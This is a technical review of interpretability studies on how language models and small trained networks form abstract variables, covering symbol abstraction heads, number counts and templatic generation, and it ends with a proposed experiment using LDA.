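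The 4-layer model was trained on sequences of 200 facts, written with 16 letters and drawn from groups of up to 10 elements. It reached almost perfect accuracy even when neither the queried fact nor its reverse had appeared earlier. It did about as well on eight-element groups it had never seen.

The researchers listed rules that could produce the answers and built test sequences for each one. The last column shows how many queries each rule can solve when copying is impossible, counting only those that the rules above it can't solve.

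| Rule | Example | Accuracy with 50 facts | Queries it can solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commutative copying | "mk = t", so "km = t" | 98% | – |
| Identity recognition | "kt = k", so t changes nothing and "tm = m" | 99% | 28.7% |
| Closure-based cancellation | "kk = m" and "kt = k", so "km" can only be t | 97% | 39.1% |
| Association | Combining facts through (ab)c = a(bc) | 60% | 16.9% |

Together, the rules can solve 84.7% of these queries, and the model solved 87.3%. It could reach a similar total without using these rules, so Todd and colleagues looked for the first three inside the model.

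In the copying experiment, patching head 3.6 from sequences with a repeated fact into sequences without one raised the correct answer's probability by 0.91. Patching any other single head raised it by no more than 0.08. Head 3.6 also copies from reversed facts, with an effect of 0.48. It does this even in groups where ab can differ from ba. In those groups, its top output token after a reversed fact was correct only 32.5% of the time but matched the token it was attending to 97% of the time.

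Identity recognition takes two steps. Head 3.1 raises the scores of both letters in the query, and head 3.6 lowers the score of the one that earlier facts show to be the identity. Using PCA on the last attention layer's output, the researchers found a direction that separates queries with an identity from the rest. Adding this direction to the states of other queries made the model answer with one of the two query letters 99.2% of the time, with almost equal scores for both. When the researchers also inserted a false fact that made the first letter look like the identity, the model chose the second letter 96.1% of the time. When the false fact made the second letter look like the identity, the model chose the first 79.6% of the time.

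Cancellation starts with the letters that belong to the same group (the closure) and rules some out. In the table's example, "kk = m" and "kt = k" rule out m and k, because combining k with different elements must give different results. Todd and colleagues trained one 16-dimensional subspace to carry the set of candidates and another to carry the set of eliminated letters. When they patched the candidate subspace from one sequence into another, the model gave the answer expected from combining the new candidates with the original eliminated letters 99.8% of the time. Patching the elimination subspace worked almost as well on queries without an identity, but only about 75% of the time when the data included queries with one.

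Both subspaces lie in the output of the last attention layer and have as many dimensions as there are letters, so they may amount to a score for each letter. Trained subspaces can also succeed through pathways that the model doesn't normally use. Two attention heads provide separate evidence for elimination. One mostly reads the answers of facts that share the query's first letter, and the other mostly reads the answers of facts that share its second letter. Both heads lower the scores of the answers they read.

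A test on quasigroups, rather than groups, strengthens the case. Quasigroups obey the cancellation rule but need not be associative or have an identity element. The model got at most 50% of quasigroup queries right when it couldn't copy the answer, but it reached 100% with about 50 facts on those where cancellation alone determines the answer.

Here too, later abilities build on earlier ones. The model first learned which letters belong together, then how to copy, and only then how to recognise identities and eliminate answers. Association came last and remained weak.

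### A number variable without numbers

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied a number variable that never appears as a token. Their networks read 1 to 20 tokens and then had to produce the same number of response tokens. Most of the experiments used recurrent networks, an older design that keeps one state vector and updates it at each token.

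DAS found a count in the recurrent networks that goes up as they process the input and down as they generate the output. Patching it changed how many tokens they produced. The count is less exact than a variable in a program, which holds 17 as precisely as 3. Patches failed more often when the numbers were large or when the old and new counts were far apart. People show similar effects when they compare numbers. Small counts were also more common in the training data, which may explain part of the pattern.

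The count appears more clearly in some networks and tasks than in others. Wider networks gave better matches. When the same token served for both reading and responding, rotations no longer isolated the count well. A more flexible linear map recovered the count with over 95% accuracy. However, the map also recovered the variables of a different algorithm that keeps two counts, so its success doesn't show which algorithm the network uses.

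Small transformers solved the task without keeping a running count. Grant and colleagues replaced the latest token's whole state after the first of two layers with one from another sequence, and the output still followed the original sequence 96.4% of the time. If each count depends on the one before, a transformer can advance it by only one token per attention layer, because each layer can use only the outputs of earlier layers, so two layers can't count to 20 this way. The transformers instead add up the contributions of all the tokens again at each step, although some also rely partly on position.

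### From small models to large ones

Experiments on these small models show that training on next-token prediction can produce a binding mechanism that nobody built in, but they don't establish that a large model trained on ordinary text has the same one. Some of what the small models learn is specific to their training data. The line-1 rule, for instance, comes from how Wu and colleagues generated their programs.

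In the September 2026 preprint *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, Jin, Deng and Wang gave almost the same task to pretrained models. With three chains to choose from, thirteen models could reliably follow only 1.4 to 3.6 assignments. Qwen3-8B got 83.5% right with three assignments and 54% with four, compared with 33% for guessing. The 37.8-million-parameter model did far better with four, but it was trained only on its version of the task.

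Qwen3-8B also moved the value by a different route from the small model, which passes it from line to line. Jin and colleagues found that the value at the start of the chain stayed in its original position until about layer 32 of 36. The model first followed a few references from the query and then copied the value directly.

However, Qwen can learn to carry information along the chain. Training an adjustment of 65,537 parameters to the states entering one layer, with all the original weights unchanged, raised accuracy on two chains of 24 assignments from 15.5% to 99%. With the adjustment, the original attention heads carried information about which chain each line belonged to from line to line. The same kind of adjustment worked better on later checkpoints of another model, OLMo. It extended the reach to 10.2 assignments after 84 billion tokens of pretraining and to 23.7 after 336 billion,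 while the unadjusted model stayed below two. Ordinary pretraining therefore seems to build much of the machinery for following long chains, but the model doesn't use it by default.

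## Attention heads that turn tokens into abstract variables

Yang and colleagues looked for abstract variables in Llama-3.1 70B, a much larger model than those in the last section. They used the ABA and ABB patterns of random tokens described earlier. Gary Marcus and colleagues used patterns of this kind in 1999 to study how seven-month-old infants learn rules.

### One prompt and three groups of heads

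Take the earlier prompt "lamp tree lamp; fish door fish; road milk", which follows ABA and should end with "road". Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of attention heads produce the answer:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads** work in early layers, at the third item of each example. At the second "lamp", the query carries the word "lamp" and matches the key at the first "lamp". The value there carries only that item's place in the example. The heads therefore write "same as the first item" at the second "lamp". This is the variable A, without the word.
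2. **Symbolic induction heads** work in middle layers, at the separator after "milk", where the answer is due. The query carries the place "third item" and matches the keys at the second "lamp" and the second "fish". The values there carry A, so the heads write A at the separator.
3. **Retrieval heads** work in late layers, also at the separator. The query carries A and matches the key at "road". The value carries the word "road", which the heads copy to the output.

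In an ABB example such as "tree lamp lamp", the query at the second "lamp" matches the second item instead, and the heads pass on B.

The abstraction step resembles the abstractor, a type of transformer that two of the study's researchers helped design for learning relations. The abstractor's attention heads compare tokens but output vectors that don't depend on which tokens they compared. Llama has no such built-in restriction, so it would have had to learn this behavior.

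The retrieval step works only if A is already present in the state at "road". Yang and colleagues assume that the model adds the variable to that state, much as it adds a binding ID, but they don't test this separately.

### Patching, attention and ablation

Patching between prompts with different rules had its main effects at the third item of each example in early layers and at the final separator in middle layers. Patching between prompts with the same rule but different answers had its main effect at the final separator in later layers. Both results fit the proposed order.

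An extended version of the study used 200 prompts for patching instead of 20. Because the model has 5,120 attention heads, some will appear to matter by chance. To set a threshold, Yang and colleagues randomly swapped the measurements from before and after each patch, and repeated this 5,000 times. They kept only heads with effects so large that chance would produce even one among all the heads less than 5% of the time, and relatively few heads passed.

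The heads that passed also attended to the expected places. Abstraction heads attended from the third item to the first in ABA examples and to the second in ABB examples. Symbolic induction heads attended from the final separator to the third items, and retrieval heads attended from the separator to the right answer. The pattern was sharper in the second example than in the first for the abstraction and symbolic induction heads.

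To test whether the model depends on these heads, the researchers removed them one after another, starting with those that had the largest patching effects. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero for each of the three groups. Removing the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers did the same damage only when almost all of them were gone. The researchers measured only the probability of the right answer, so the results don't show whether the damaged model could still handle other tasks, or whether it gave the other word in the query, as a model that had lost only the rule might.

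### What the queries, keys and values carry

Yang and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to check what each vector represents. The first number in the table is the correlation between the measured similarities among vectors and the pattern expected if they represent the variable. The second is the correlation with the pattern expected if they represent the word.

| Heads | Queries | Keys | Values | Outputs |
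|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.30 / 0.41 | 0.62 / 0.22 | 0.67 / 0.17 | 0.56 / 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | – | – | 0.69 / 0.19 | 0.69 / 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.57 / 0.06 | 0.50 / 0.23 | 0.07 / 0.55 | 0.11 / 0.35 |

The retrieval heads fit the account well because their queries follow the variable and their values follow the word. The abstraction heads' keys fit less well, since they should carry the word but mostly follow the variable. But the researchers measured these keys at the first two items, where A is always the first item and B the second, so the 0.62 could reflect the item's position rather than the variable.

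The researchers compared two other possibilities for the queries and keys of the symbolic induction heads. An ordinary induction head attends to positions that follow the same token, so a symbolic version might attend to positions that follow the same variable, or it might attend to the same position within each example. Three-item patterns can't separate these possibilities, so the researchers used the four-item patterns AABA, ABCB and ABCC. Position within the example matched better, with correlations of 0.63 for queries and 0.73 for keys, compared with 0.33 and 0.29 for the previous variable. "Induction" is therefore a loose name for this step, which seems to find the same position in earlier examples and copy the variable stored there.

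Because the heads' outputs still contain some information about the word, the researchers trained a linear probe to distinguish A from B and tested it on prompts with entirely different tokens. The probe was right more than 98% of the time for both the abstraction heads and the symbolic induction heads.

The variable patterns were weaker on prompts that the model got wrong. For abstraction heads, the correlation fell from 0.52 on correct prompts to 0.47 on errors, and for symbolic induction heads it fell from 0.63 to 0.49. The larger drop for symbolic induction heads suggests that errors arise more often when the model carries the variable over to the new example than when it first infers the variable.

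### Ordinary induction heads and function vectors

To identify ordinary induction heads, researchers give the model a sequence of random tokens twice and measure how much each token in the repeat attends to the token that followed its first occurrence. In Llama-3.1 70B, this score had a correlation of only 0.11 with the patching score for symbolic induction, so largely different heads perform the two kinds of induction. Ordinary induction heads couldn't complete the pattern because "road" and "milk" don't appear in the earlier examples.

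Function vectors, the sums of head outputs that can make a model carry out a task, are much more closely related to symbolic induction. The patching score that identifies their heads correlated with it at 0.86 in the extended study, up from 0.82 in the first version.

Yang and colleagues conclude that these are essentially the same heads. But both scores come from patching the same position on the same task, so we should expect some agreement. Using function-vector scores from an unrelated task would make the comparison stricter.

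Function-vector scores measured at the third item of each example instead had a correlation of 0.47 with symbol abstraction and 0.06 with symbolic induction. The model may therefore form a piece of the function vector within each example and combine the pieces at the end. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) describes a similar sequence in Gemma-2 2B. It also reports that the step within examples matters more for some tasks than others, and may matter more when the examples are ambiguous.

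### Other models and tasks

The extended study covers 13 models from four families. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models were nearly perfect with ten examples, and all had significant heads of each kind in the expected order. The four GPT-2 models did poorly, and had very few abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB.

The GPT-2 models are an exception to this account and also a problem for it, because they still had significant symbolic induction heads, which are supposed to read variables that abstraction heads have written. Either many weak heads do the abstraction in GPT-2, or a head can get a high symbolic induction score by responding to something other than those variables.

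Yang and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1 70B on two kinds of analogy. In letter strings, the prompt showed changes such as "i j k" to "i j l", and the model had to apply the same change to new letters. It got 99% right when the last letter moved forward in the alphabet and 82% when the first letter moved back. In verbal analogies, it had to continue a series of synonyms or antonyms. It scored 77% on synonyms and 88% on antonyms, but it only had to choose between the right word and the word the other relation would give, so chance was 50%.

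In the patching experiments, the same stages appeared in the same order in both tasks, but often in different heads. The table shows how strongly the heads' scores on one rule or task correlated with their scores on another.

| Comparison | Symbol abstraction | Symbolic induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Two letter-string rules | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.19 | −0.63 | 0.46 |
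| ABA/ABB and letter strings | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| ABA/ABB and verbal analogies | 0.08 | 0.36 | −0.10 |

The abstraction heads hardly overlap between these tasks, though a head that turns any token into a variable should matter in all of them. For synonyms and antonyms, the heads that mattered for one relation tended either not to matter for the other or to shift the output in the wrong direction. The tasks seem to share a sequence of steps rather than one general-purpose circuit.

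Letter strings need a further step because the answer may not be in the prompt. Patching suggests that the model first retrieves the old letter and that MLPs in later layers then move it along the alphabet.

### What more examples change

Llama-3.1 70B needs only two examples, but smaller models need more, so researchers can watch the stages develop. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) tracks this development in Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. On ABA patterns, Gemma's accuracy rose from 17% with one example to 93% with four and 99% with ten.

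The strongest heads were mostly the same regardless of the number of examples. In Gemma, four of the five strongest symbolic induction heads with one example stayed in the top five at every other number tested. The strongest symbolic induction head's patching score on ABB rose from 0.9 with one example to 7.4 with ten, and the strongest retrieval head's score rose from 1.3 to 7.0.

These scores are differences in logits, which also grow as a model becomes more confident. Unless they are divided by the total difference between the two prompts, they can't show whether a head accounts for a larger share of the answer. The scores also didn't always grow with more examples. In Qwen, the strongest symbolic induction head's score rose from 2.20 with one example to 3.51 with two, then fell to 1.67 with ten. One of Qwen's strongest retrieval heads also ranked among its top symbolic induction heads,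 so the stages are less distinct in that model.

Wessel then patched head outputs from prompts with ten examples into prompts that ended with the same two words but had one example or none. With no examples, nothing indicates a rule, and Gemma almost never continues "road milk" with "road". The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the ABA rule.

| Model and number of examples | No patch | Symbolic induction heads | Same heads, donor with different words | Retrieval heads | All groups | Random heads |
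|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, none | 1.0 | 31.0 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 56.0 | 0.5 |
| Gemma, one | 16.5 | 70.5 | 54.0 | 67.0 | 87.5 | 9.0 |
| Llama, none | 2.5 | 35.5 | 38.5 | 48.0 | 72.0 | 5.0 |
| Llama, one | 59.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 84.5 | 94.5 | 66.5 |
| Qwen, none | 0.0 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 15.5 | 44.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen, one | 27.0 | 82.5 | 56.0 | 86.0 | 95.5 | 30.0 |

Supplying the rule accounts for only part of Gemma's rise from 1% to 56%. The prompts share their last two words, so a retrieval head's saved output can contain the answer. Wessel argues that this can't explain the result because patching the retrieval heads alone gives only 17.5%. In Llama and Qwen, though, patching the retrieval heads alone works better than patching the symbolic induction heads alone.

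Patching all the groups together also replaces the output of the retrieval heads, so the patched induction heads can't affect the answer through those heads. The extra accuracy must come through another path, perhaps weaker retrieval heads that didn't pass the significance test.

The column for donors with different words is the best evidence that the heads carry a rule, because a donor that never contained "road" can't supply that word. Patching from these donors worked as well as ordinary patching in Llama, kept about 70% of the gain in Gemma, and failed in Qwen when the prompt had no examples. Qwen did better on ABB, where accuracy rose from 2.5% to 26.5%.

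Wessel also tested whether a function vector could replace the examples. She averaged the outputs of 29 heads in Gemma over many prompts with ten examples, summed the averages, and inserted the result at layer 12 of prompts with no examples. This raised accuracy on ABA to 86%. Removing nine retrieval heads lowered it to 13%, while removing seven symbolic induction heads lowered it only to 65%. The effect of the rule information on the answer therefore depends on the retrieval heads.

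However, the vector had to be 25 times its normal length. At normal length, accuracy was 2%, and at ten times that length it was 55%. Random vectors as long as the enlarged one didn't help, so the direction matters. But a state this far from normal may not work the same way as one that examples produce.

Wessel concludes that examples strengthen a signal in a circuit that exists before the model reads them. Any mechanism that uses the examples must already exist in some form, because examples don't change the weights. It is more informative that largely the same heads carry the rule whether the model is mostly wrong or almost always right. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement* (2025), more examples also made a circuit more important to the answer in tasks that combine several facts. That circuit was much weaker and noisier in a 2-billion-parameter model than in a 27-billion-parameter one.

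### What makes the heads appear in training

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained models from scratch on prompts with one example and two query words. Their main model, which had the same size and design as GPT-2 small, developed three abstraction heads with the expected attention, similarity and patching results. Webb also co-wrote the Llama study.

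The model brings both query words into the state at the final position, where they occupy separate subspaces for A and B. Later layers then rotate the state according to the rule so that the right word lies where the output step reads it. The model does this without developing symbolic induction or retrieval heads. In support of this mechanism, a probe trained on ABA prompts and tested on ABB prompts identified a word's role perfectly in layers 0 to 4 and the right answer perfectly from layer 7 onward.

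To compare models, Li and Webb measured how easily they could reverse the rule each model followed. They averaged the model's state at the third item separately for ABA and ABB prompts, then added the difference between the two averages to that position at every layer. The flip rate is the percentage of prompts where the model then gave the answer expected under the other rule.

| What varied in training | Less varied data | Flip rate | More varied data | Flip rate |
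|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different prompts | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 words | 0% | 500 words or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Words that appear in only one role | All | Near 0% | None | 98% |

The comparison varies both the number of rules and their length, because the ten rules have five items each while ABA and ABB have three. The longer patterns might contribute to the effect. Training models on two rules and on ten rules of the same length would separate the two factors.

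With 50 or 100 words, the models reached 95% accuracy while the flip rate was still at most 5%. The flip rate rose sharply only after much more training. Li and Webb describe the early solution as relying on simple statistics about individual words. That makes sense when some words appear only as A or only as B, but in the vocabulary experiment any word could fill either role, so the rule could not be inferred from a single word.

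A lookup table of whole examples seems more likely there. Fifty words can form only 4,900 ABA and ABB examples, so each would appear about 400 times in 2 million training prompts. With 500 words, each would appear about four times, and with 10,000 words most would never appear. A much smaller model with two layers skipped the early phase. Its flip rate was already 96% by the time it learned the task with 50 words, possibly because it had too little capacity for a lookup table.

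The early solution also generalizes badly. When each word in a 100-word vocabulary had only one role in training, the model failed if the researchers reversed the roles. Models trained with a large enough vocabulary passed this test, even though no word had changed roles in training. Todd and colleagues similarly suggest that their models learned symbolic strategies because no letter kept the same meaning from one sequence to the next.

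The design of the network mattered less than the data. Li and Webb removed features of the transformer that might help with symbols, such as separate queries, keys and values. The flip rate stayed at 100% in two variants and averaged about 90% in a third, where a small network replaced the dot product in attention. An MLP with no attention also reached 100% in all five runs, but it took about 40,000 training steps to learn the task, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. The transformer and the MLP both reached 100% in a separate task that paired entities with attributes.

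The MLP receives all five tokens at once in fixed positions, so it doesn't need to find anything in a prompt of unknown length. The test on the MLP is also less specific, because the researchers added the difference to its whole state. Its success shows that a network without attention can learn a common direction for the rule, but not that such a network could replace the heads in Llama. Depth may not matter much for this simple task either, since *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that a two-layer model can learn an abstract template.

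### In what sense the heads are symbolic

*Illusion or Algorithm?* describes a wider dispute over whether models learn from examples by using memorised data or by running a symbolic algorithm. Yang and colleagues set two requirements for calling the heads in Llama "symbolic". A variable must have the same representation whatever fills it, and it must act as a pointer to content stored elsewhere.

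In Llama 3.1-8B, patching works fully even when the state comes from a prompt with different words. It should fail if the heads store associations between particular words and particular answers, as they might on a non-symbolic account. The probe's success on new words in the 70-billion-parameter model is further evidence against such associations. In Gemma and Qwen, patching works less well when the words change, which suggests that the heads combine an abstract rule with information about particular words. Yang and colleagues leave open whether Llama runs a symbolic process exactly or only approximates one.

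The small model that Li and Webb trained meets only one of the two requirements. It has a common representation of the rule, but it doesn't need a pointer because it brings both words to the final position before choosing between them. Its 100% flip rate therefore can't establish symbol processing in Yang and colleagues' sense.

An account based on position is harder to rule out. A head that carries "copy the first item" and one that carries "copy whatever fills A" behave identically on ABA and ABB, because A is always the first item. An instruction to copy from a position is still a pointer and works for any word, but it is much less general than a variable.

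Four-item patterns could test whether the output of the symbolic induction heads represents "the second different word" or "the item in second place". Suppose a prompt follows AABA and ends with "road road milk", so the right answer is "road". The experiment patches in the heads' output from a prompt that follows ABCB, where the answer repeats the second item. The model should switch to "milk" if the output represents the second different word, but still answer "road" if it represents the item in second place. A patch that has no effect would also leave the answer as "road". Repeating the test with AABB, where the normal answer is "milk", would expose such a patch, because the model should now switch to "road" if the output represents the item in second place and still answer "milk" if it represents the second different word. Yang and colleagues used AABA, ABCB and ABCC to compare queries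 and keys, but report no patching experiment of this kind.

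## Templates and constituents: do all symbols of a phrase share a subspace?

Each variable in the ABA and ABB patterns stands for one word, but in the passive sentence "my big dog was chased by a small black cat", the variables stand for phrases of three and four words, which a model has to move as blocks. It could keep track of the phrases by giving every word of a phrase the same label in some subspace of the residual stream.

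### The templatic generation task

Smolensky and colleagues call this kind of problem templatic generation. The prompt shows one question with its answer, then a new question that the model has to answer using the same template. A template consists of slots, which can hold constituents of any length, and fixed symbols that separate the slots.

| Template | Example in the prompt | New question | Right answer |
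|---|---|---|---|
| x was v by y → v ( y , x ) | the program was translated by a compiler → translated ( a compiler , the program ) | my big dog was chased by a small black cat | chased ( a small black cat , my big dog ) |
| x '? y → y = . | oy xf kq be '? jp → jp = . | jf ty zu np '? cx | cx = . |
| x # y → y # x | B C # D E → D E # B C | F G # J K L | J K L # F G |

The nonsense template in the middle row drops one constituent and adds symbols that were not in the question. Knowing English does not help with it. The last row is a version of the swap template that Smolensky and colleagues use to explain their method.

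Several restrictions ensure that one example is enough to determine the answer. Separators stay the same in both questions, and the constituents must change. No symbol can occur twice within a question or within an answer. This last rule excludes many ordinary sentences, such as "the dog was chased by the cat", which repeats "the".

In September and October 2024, the researchers gave twelve language models 100 nonsense prompts each. GPT-4 did best, with 75% right. Llama 3.1 405B got 60% and Llama 3.1 8B only 5%. These models are now old, so the scores don't show what the best models of 2026 can do.

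The researchers also trained small networks from scratch on about 280,000 prompts, each with one, two or four constituents of one, two or four symbols. The table compares three of these networks with a transformer whose weights the researchers set by hand.

| Network | Prompts like those in training | New symbols | Constituents of 7 symbols | 7 constituents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-style transformer | 99.97% | 0.74% | 69.1% | 22.5% |
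| Attention-only version | 99.89% | 0.70% | 71.2% | 33.5% |
| Mamba, a design without attention | 91.36% | 1.37% | 0% | 7.4% |
| Hand-built transformer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The trained networks almost always failed on new symbols. Smolensky and colleagues conclude that the networks' learning was tied to particular symbols rather than to the abstract pattern. The training data may have made the failure worse. The "new" symbols were pairs of capital letters, which appeared in training only in prompts that repeat a single symbol, so a network could have learned to treat capitals as a sign of that simpler task.

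The researchers wrote the hand-built network's rules for this task, so its score on 1,000 prompts of each kind is a check that the rules are correct, not evidence about learning.

### How the hand-built transformer works

At each position, the network stores the values of a set of variables. For the new question in the swap prompt, three of them end up like this:

| | F | G | # | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
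| Region | new question | new question | new question | new question | new question | new question |
| Slot | x | x | # | y | y | y |
| First in its slot? | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no |

Each variable has its own block of numbers in the state, and so its own subspace. Within a block, one number is 1 and the rest are 0, and the place of the 1 gives the variable's value. By default, the network's state at each position has 41 blocks of 96 numbers, or 3,936 numbers.

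Each layer has a single attention head that carries out one rule of the form "if this condition holds, take this action". Cognitive scientists call such a rule a production and have long used systems of productions to model human thought. A compiler turns the rules, written in PSL (Production System Language), into weights.

The head's queries and keys test the condition. The query holds the variable values that the current position N is looking for, and the key holds the values at another position n. The match between them is

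match(N, n) = query(N) · key(n) / ‖query(N)‖²

With this code, the dot product counts the variables on which query and key agree. Dividing it by the number of variables in the query gives a score of 1 only if all of them agree. By default, the head reads only from the first position that scores 1, whereas ordinary attention spreads its weight over many positions.

The head's value vector carries out the action:

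new state = cleanup(old state + 2 × value)

If the action sets the slot to y, the entry for y rises to at least 2 while the entry for the old value stays at 1. The cleanup step then sets the largest entry in each block to 1 and the others to 0, so the new value overwrites the old one.

#### Parsing and then generating

The network parses the whole prompt before it produces anything:

1. It marks the four regions: the example question, the example answer, the new question and the start of the new answer.
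2. It marks the symbols that occur in both questions as separators.
3. It gives each constituent symbol in the example answer the slot of the matching symbol in the example question. Anything left over in the answer must be fixed text.
4. In the new question, it gives the first symbol after each separator the slot that followed the same separator in the example.
5. It copies that slot from each symbol to the next until it reaches another separator.

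After the last step, every symbol of a constituent has the same slot value. A variable then switches off the parsing rules and turns on the generation rules.

Suppose the network has produced "J". One rule looks in the new question for a symbol that comes just after J and isn't the first in its slot. It finds K and copies both the symbol and its slot, as an induction head does. After "J K L" the rule finds nothing more to copy, so another rule looks up what follows slot y in the example answer. This is the separator "#", which the network finds in the new question and outputs. Slot x comes next, and the network starts on "F G".

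#### What it shows about transformers

Smolensky and colleagues prove that PSL can express any computation a computer can perform. The proof relies on letting a group of layers repeat until a condition is met. According to the abstract of the November 2025 journal version, the work concerns what transformers can compute, not what they can learn.

The network also differs from a language model in that it has no MLPs, can repeat layers, and passes its whole final state to the next position during generation instead of only the chosen token. One of its parsing rules depends on later text, because a symbol in the example question counts as a separator only if it occurs again in the new question. The network needs 29 layers, one for each rule, but the small trained transformers solve the task with far fewer, so they can't be running the same program one rule at a time.

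PSL's predecessor RASP is a programming language from Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav. Lindner and colleagues later built Tracr, which compiles a subset of RASP programs into transformers. In an online appendix, Smolensky and colleagues explain that Tracr assigns each intermediate result of a program its own subspace. PSL instead assigns subspaces to lasting properties of a symbol, such as its slot, so a researcher can look for the same properties in a trained model without knowing what program it runs.

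The slot labels cover only flat templates. Preliminary work extends the rules to nested expressions such as "swap (twice (a b), swap (c, d))", where one constituent contains others, but Smolensky and colleagues note that extending their labels to recursive structure raises several challenges.

### Two hypotheses about trained models

The design suggests many hypotheses about trained transformers. For example, each rule predicts where some attention head should look. Two others concern how a trained model represents the parse:

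- **Constituent hypothesis:** For each constituent, there is a subspace in which all of its symbols have the same projection.
- **Slot hypothesis:** For each type of constituent, there is a subspace in which all symbols in constituents of that type have the same projection. In this task, the type is the slot.

In the passive example, the constituent hypothesis concerns what "a", "small", "black" and "cat" have in common within one sentence, while the slot hypothesis concerns what they share with "a compiler", which fills the same slot in another sentence. The hand-built network satisfies both hypotheses because the slot variable alone groups constituents of the same type, and slot and region together identify a single constituent. Marking parts by shared values comes from GLOM, a model proposed by Geoffrey Hinton.

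Taken literally, the constituent hypothesis is true of any network. In a model with 4,096-dimensional states, the states of four words differ along at most three independent directions, so their projections onto the remaining 4,093 dimensions are identical, whether or not the words form a phrase. The slot hypothesis can also be satisfied trivially, by any direction along which no state varies. To be testable, either hypothesis must require a single subspace that works for new prompts and in which different constituents, or different slots, have different projections.

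### Testing the hypotheses with LDA

Smolensky and colleagues did not test these two hypotheses on a trained model, and no published study appears to have tested them using LDA. The design described here follows from the hypotheses and is not a reported experiment.

It starts with the slot hypothesis:

1. Choose a model with open weights and give it prompts with two or more examples. Use random symbols that are single tokens, let every symbol fill every slot equally often, and keep the prompts that the model answers correctly.
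2. Save the state at each constituent symbol in the last question, and label it with its slot. States from the first question won't do, because a language model can't look ahead to find out which symbols are separators.
3. Fit LDA separately at each layer.
4. Test the directions on symbols and constituent lengths that were not used to fit them, for example by fitting on lengths 1, 2 and 4 and testing on 3 and 7.

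High accuracy in the last step isn't enough. Here are two invented sets of coordinates along one LDA direction:

| | F | G | # | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared label | 1.0 | 1.0 | – | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Steady drift | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1.0 |

A cut-off at 0.2 separates the two slots perfectly in both rows, but only the row with the shared label fits the hypothesis. In the other row, the coordinate falls with position. J and L are 0.8 apart, more than half the distance between the averages of the two constituents (1.4). The test therefore has to measure both whether a classifier can separate the constituents and how much the symbols within each one differ.

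#### Ruling out position and order

Varying the length of the constituents helps separate slot from position, because the fourth symbol is then sometimes in slot x and sometimes in slot y. A stricter control keeps the last question the same and changes only the examples before it. In the question "F G # H J % K L", H and J belong to slot y if the earlier examples use "#" as the separator, and to slot x if they use "%". H and J have the same positions and neighbours in the question either way, so a direction that distinguishes the two cases must depend on how the examples divide the question.

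Such a direction could still encode the number of separators passed so far, since slot y always comes after slot x in these questions. The answers in the examples can distinguish slot from order because they reverse the order. In "D E # B C", the symbols D and E belong to slot y but come first. Directions fitted on the questions should group D and E with other symbols from slot y if they encode the slot, and with symbols from slot x if they encode order.

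#### Finding a label for each constituent

Testing the constituent hypothesis requires different labels, with each constituent in each prompt as its own class. LDA then searches for directions along which symbols from the same constituent lie close together and symbols from different constituents lie far apart. The test uses constituents from new prompts.

Nearby tokens tend to have similar states even when they belong to different constituents, because attention heads mix information from neighbours. Comparisons within and between constituents should therefore hold distance fixed. In "F G # J K L", J and L are two positions apart in the same constituent, while G and J are two positions apart in different ones. If the symbols of a constituent share a subspace, J and L should have more similar projections than G and J.

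This comparison can't show whether the model marks individual constituents or only slots, because G and J also fill different slots. To find out, the researcher has to compare constituents that fill the same slot in different examples. Long constituents help control for distance, because their first and last symbols can be as far apart as two symbols from neighbouring examples.

#### Exchanging the labels

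If the model uses the slot labels, exchanging them should change the order of its answer. Suppose the last question is "F G # J K", so the right answer is "J K # F G". The researcher exchanges the slot components of F and J, and those of G and K. Subspace patching, as Makelov and colleagues define it, leaves the perpendicular part of each state unchanged, so the symbols should stay in place. For constituents of unequal length, the researcher can instead add or subtract the average difference between the slots.

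| What the two constituents exchange | Answer if the model finds them by slot label | Answer if it finds them by place in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | J K # F G | J K # F G |
| Slot components | F G # J K | J K # F G |
| Everything except the slot components | F G # J K | F G # J K |
| Whole states | J K # F G | F G # J K |

The exchange has to cover the chosen layer and all later ones, because later layers could otherwise recompute the original labels from the separators. It also has to happen before the model passes the information to other positions. A random subspace is a weak control here, for the reasons given earlier. A better control would move the states the same distance along directions unrelated to the slot. One advantage of LDA over DAS in this test is that it is less likely to find a dormant pathway, because it doesn't choose directions for their effect on the answer.

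Another variation would test whether the model uses the label on every symbol. A model could label only the first symbol of each constituent and copy the rest with an induction head. The hand-built network needs the later labels too, because it uses the last symbol's slot to look up what comes next. If the researcher changed only K's slot from y to x, this network would output "J K" and then stop, because nothing follows slot x in the example. A trained model that continued correctly after the same change would not be using K's label in this way.

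#### What each result would mean

| Result | Constituent hypothesis | Slot hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols of new constituents group together, and constituents in the same slot remain distinct | Supported | Not settled |
| Symbols group by slot in new prompts, after controls for position and order | Supported only as far as a shared slot label implies it | Supported |
| Only the first or last symbol of each constituent carries the label | Evidence against | Evidence against |
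| The groups disappear when position is held fixed | Evidence against | Evidence against |
| The groups remain, but exchanging the labels doesn't change the order | The label may exist without being used | The same |

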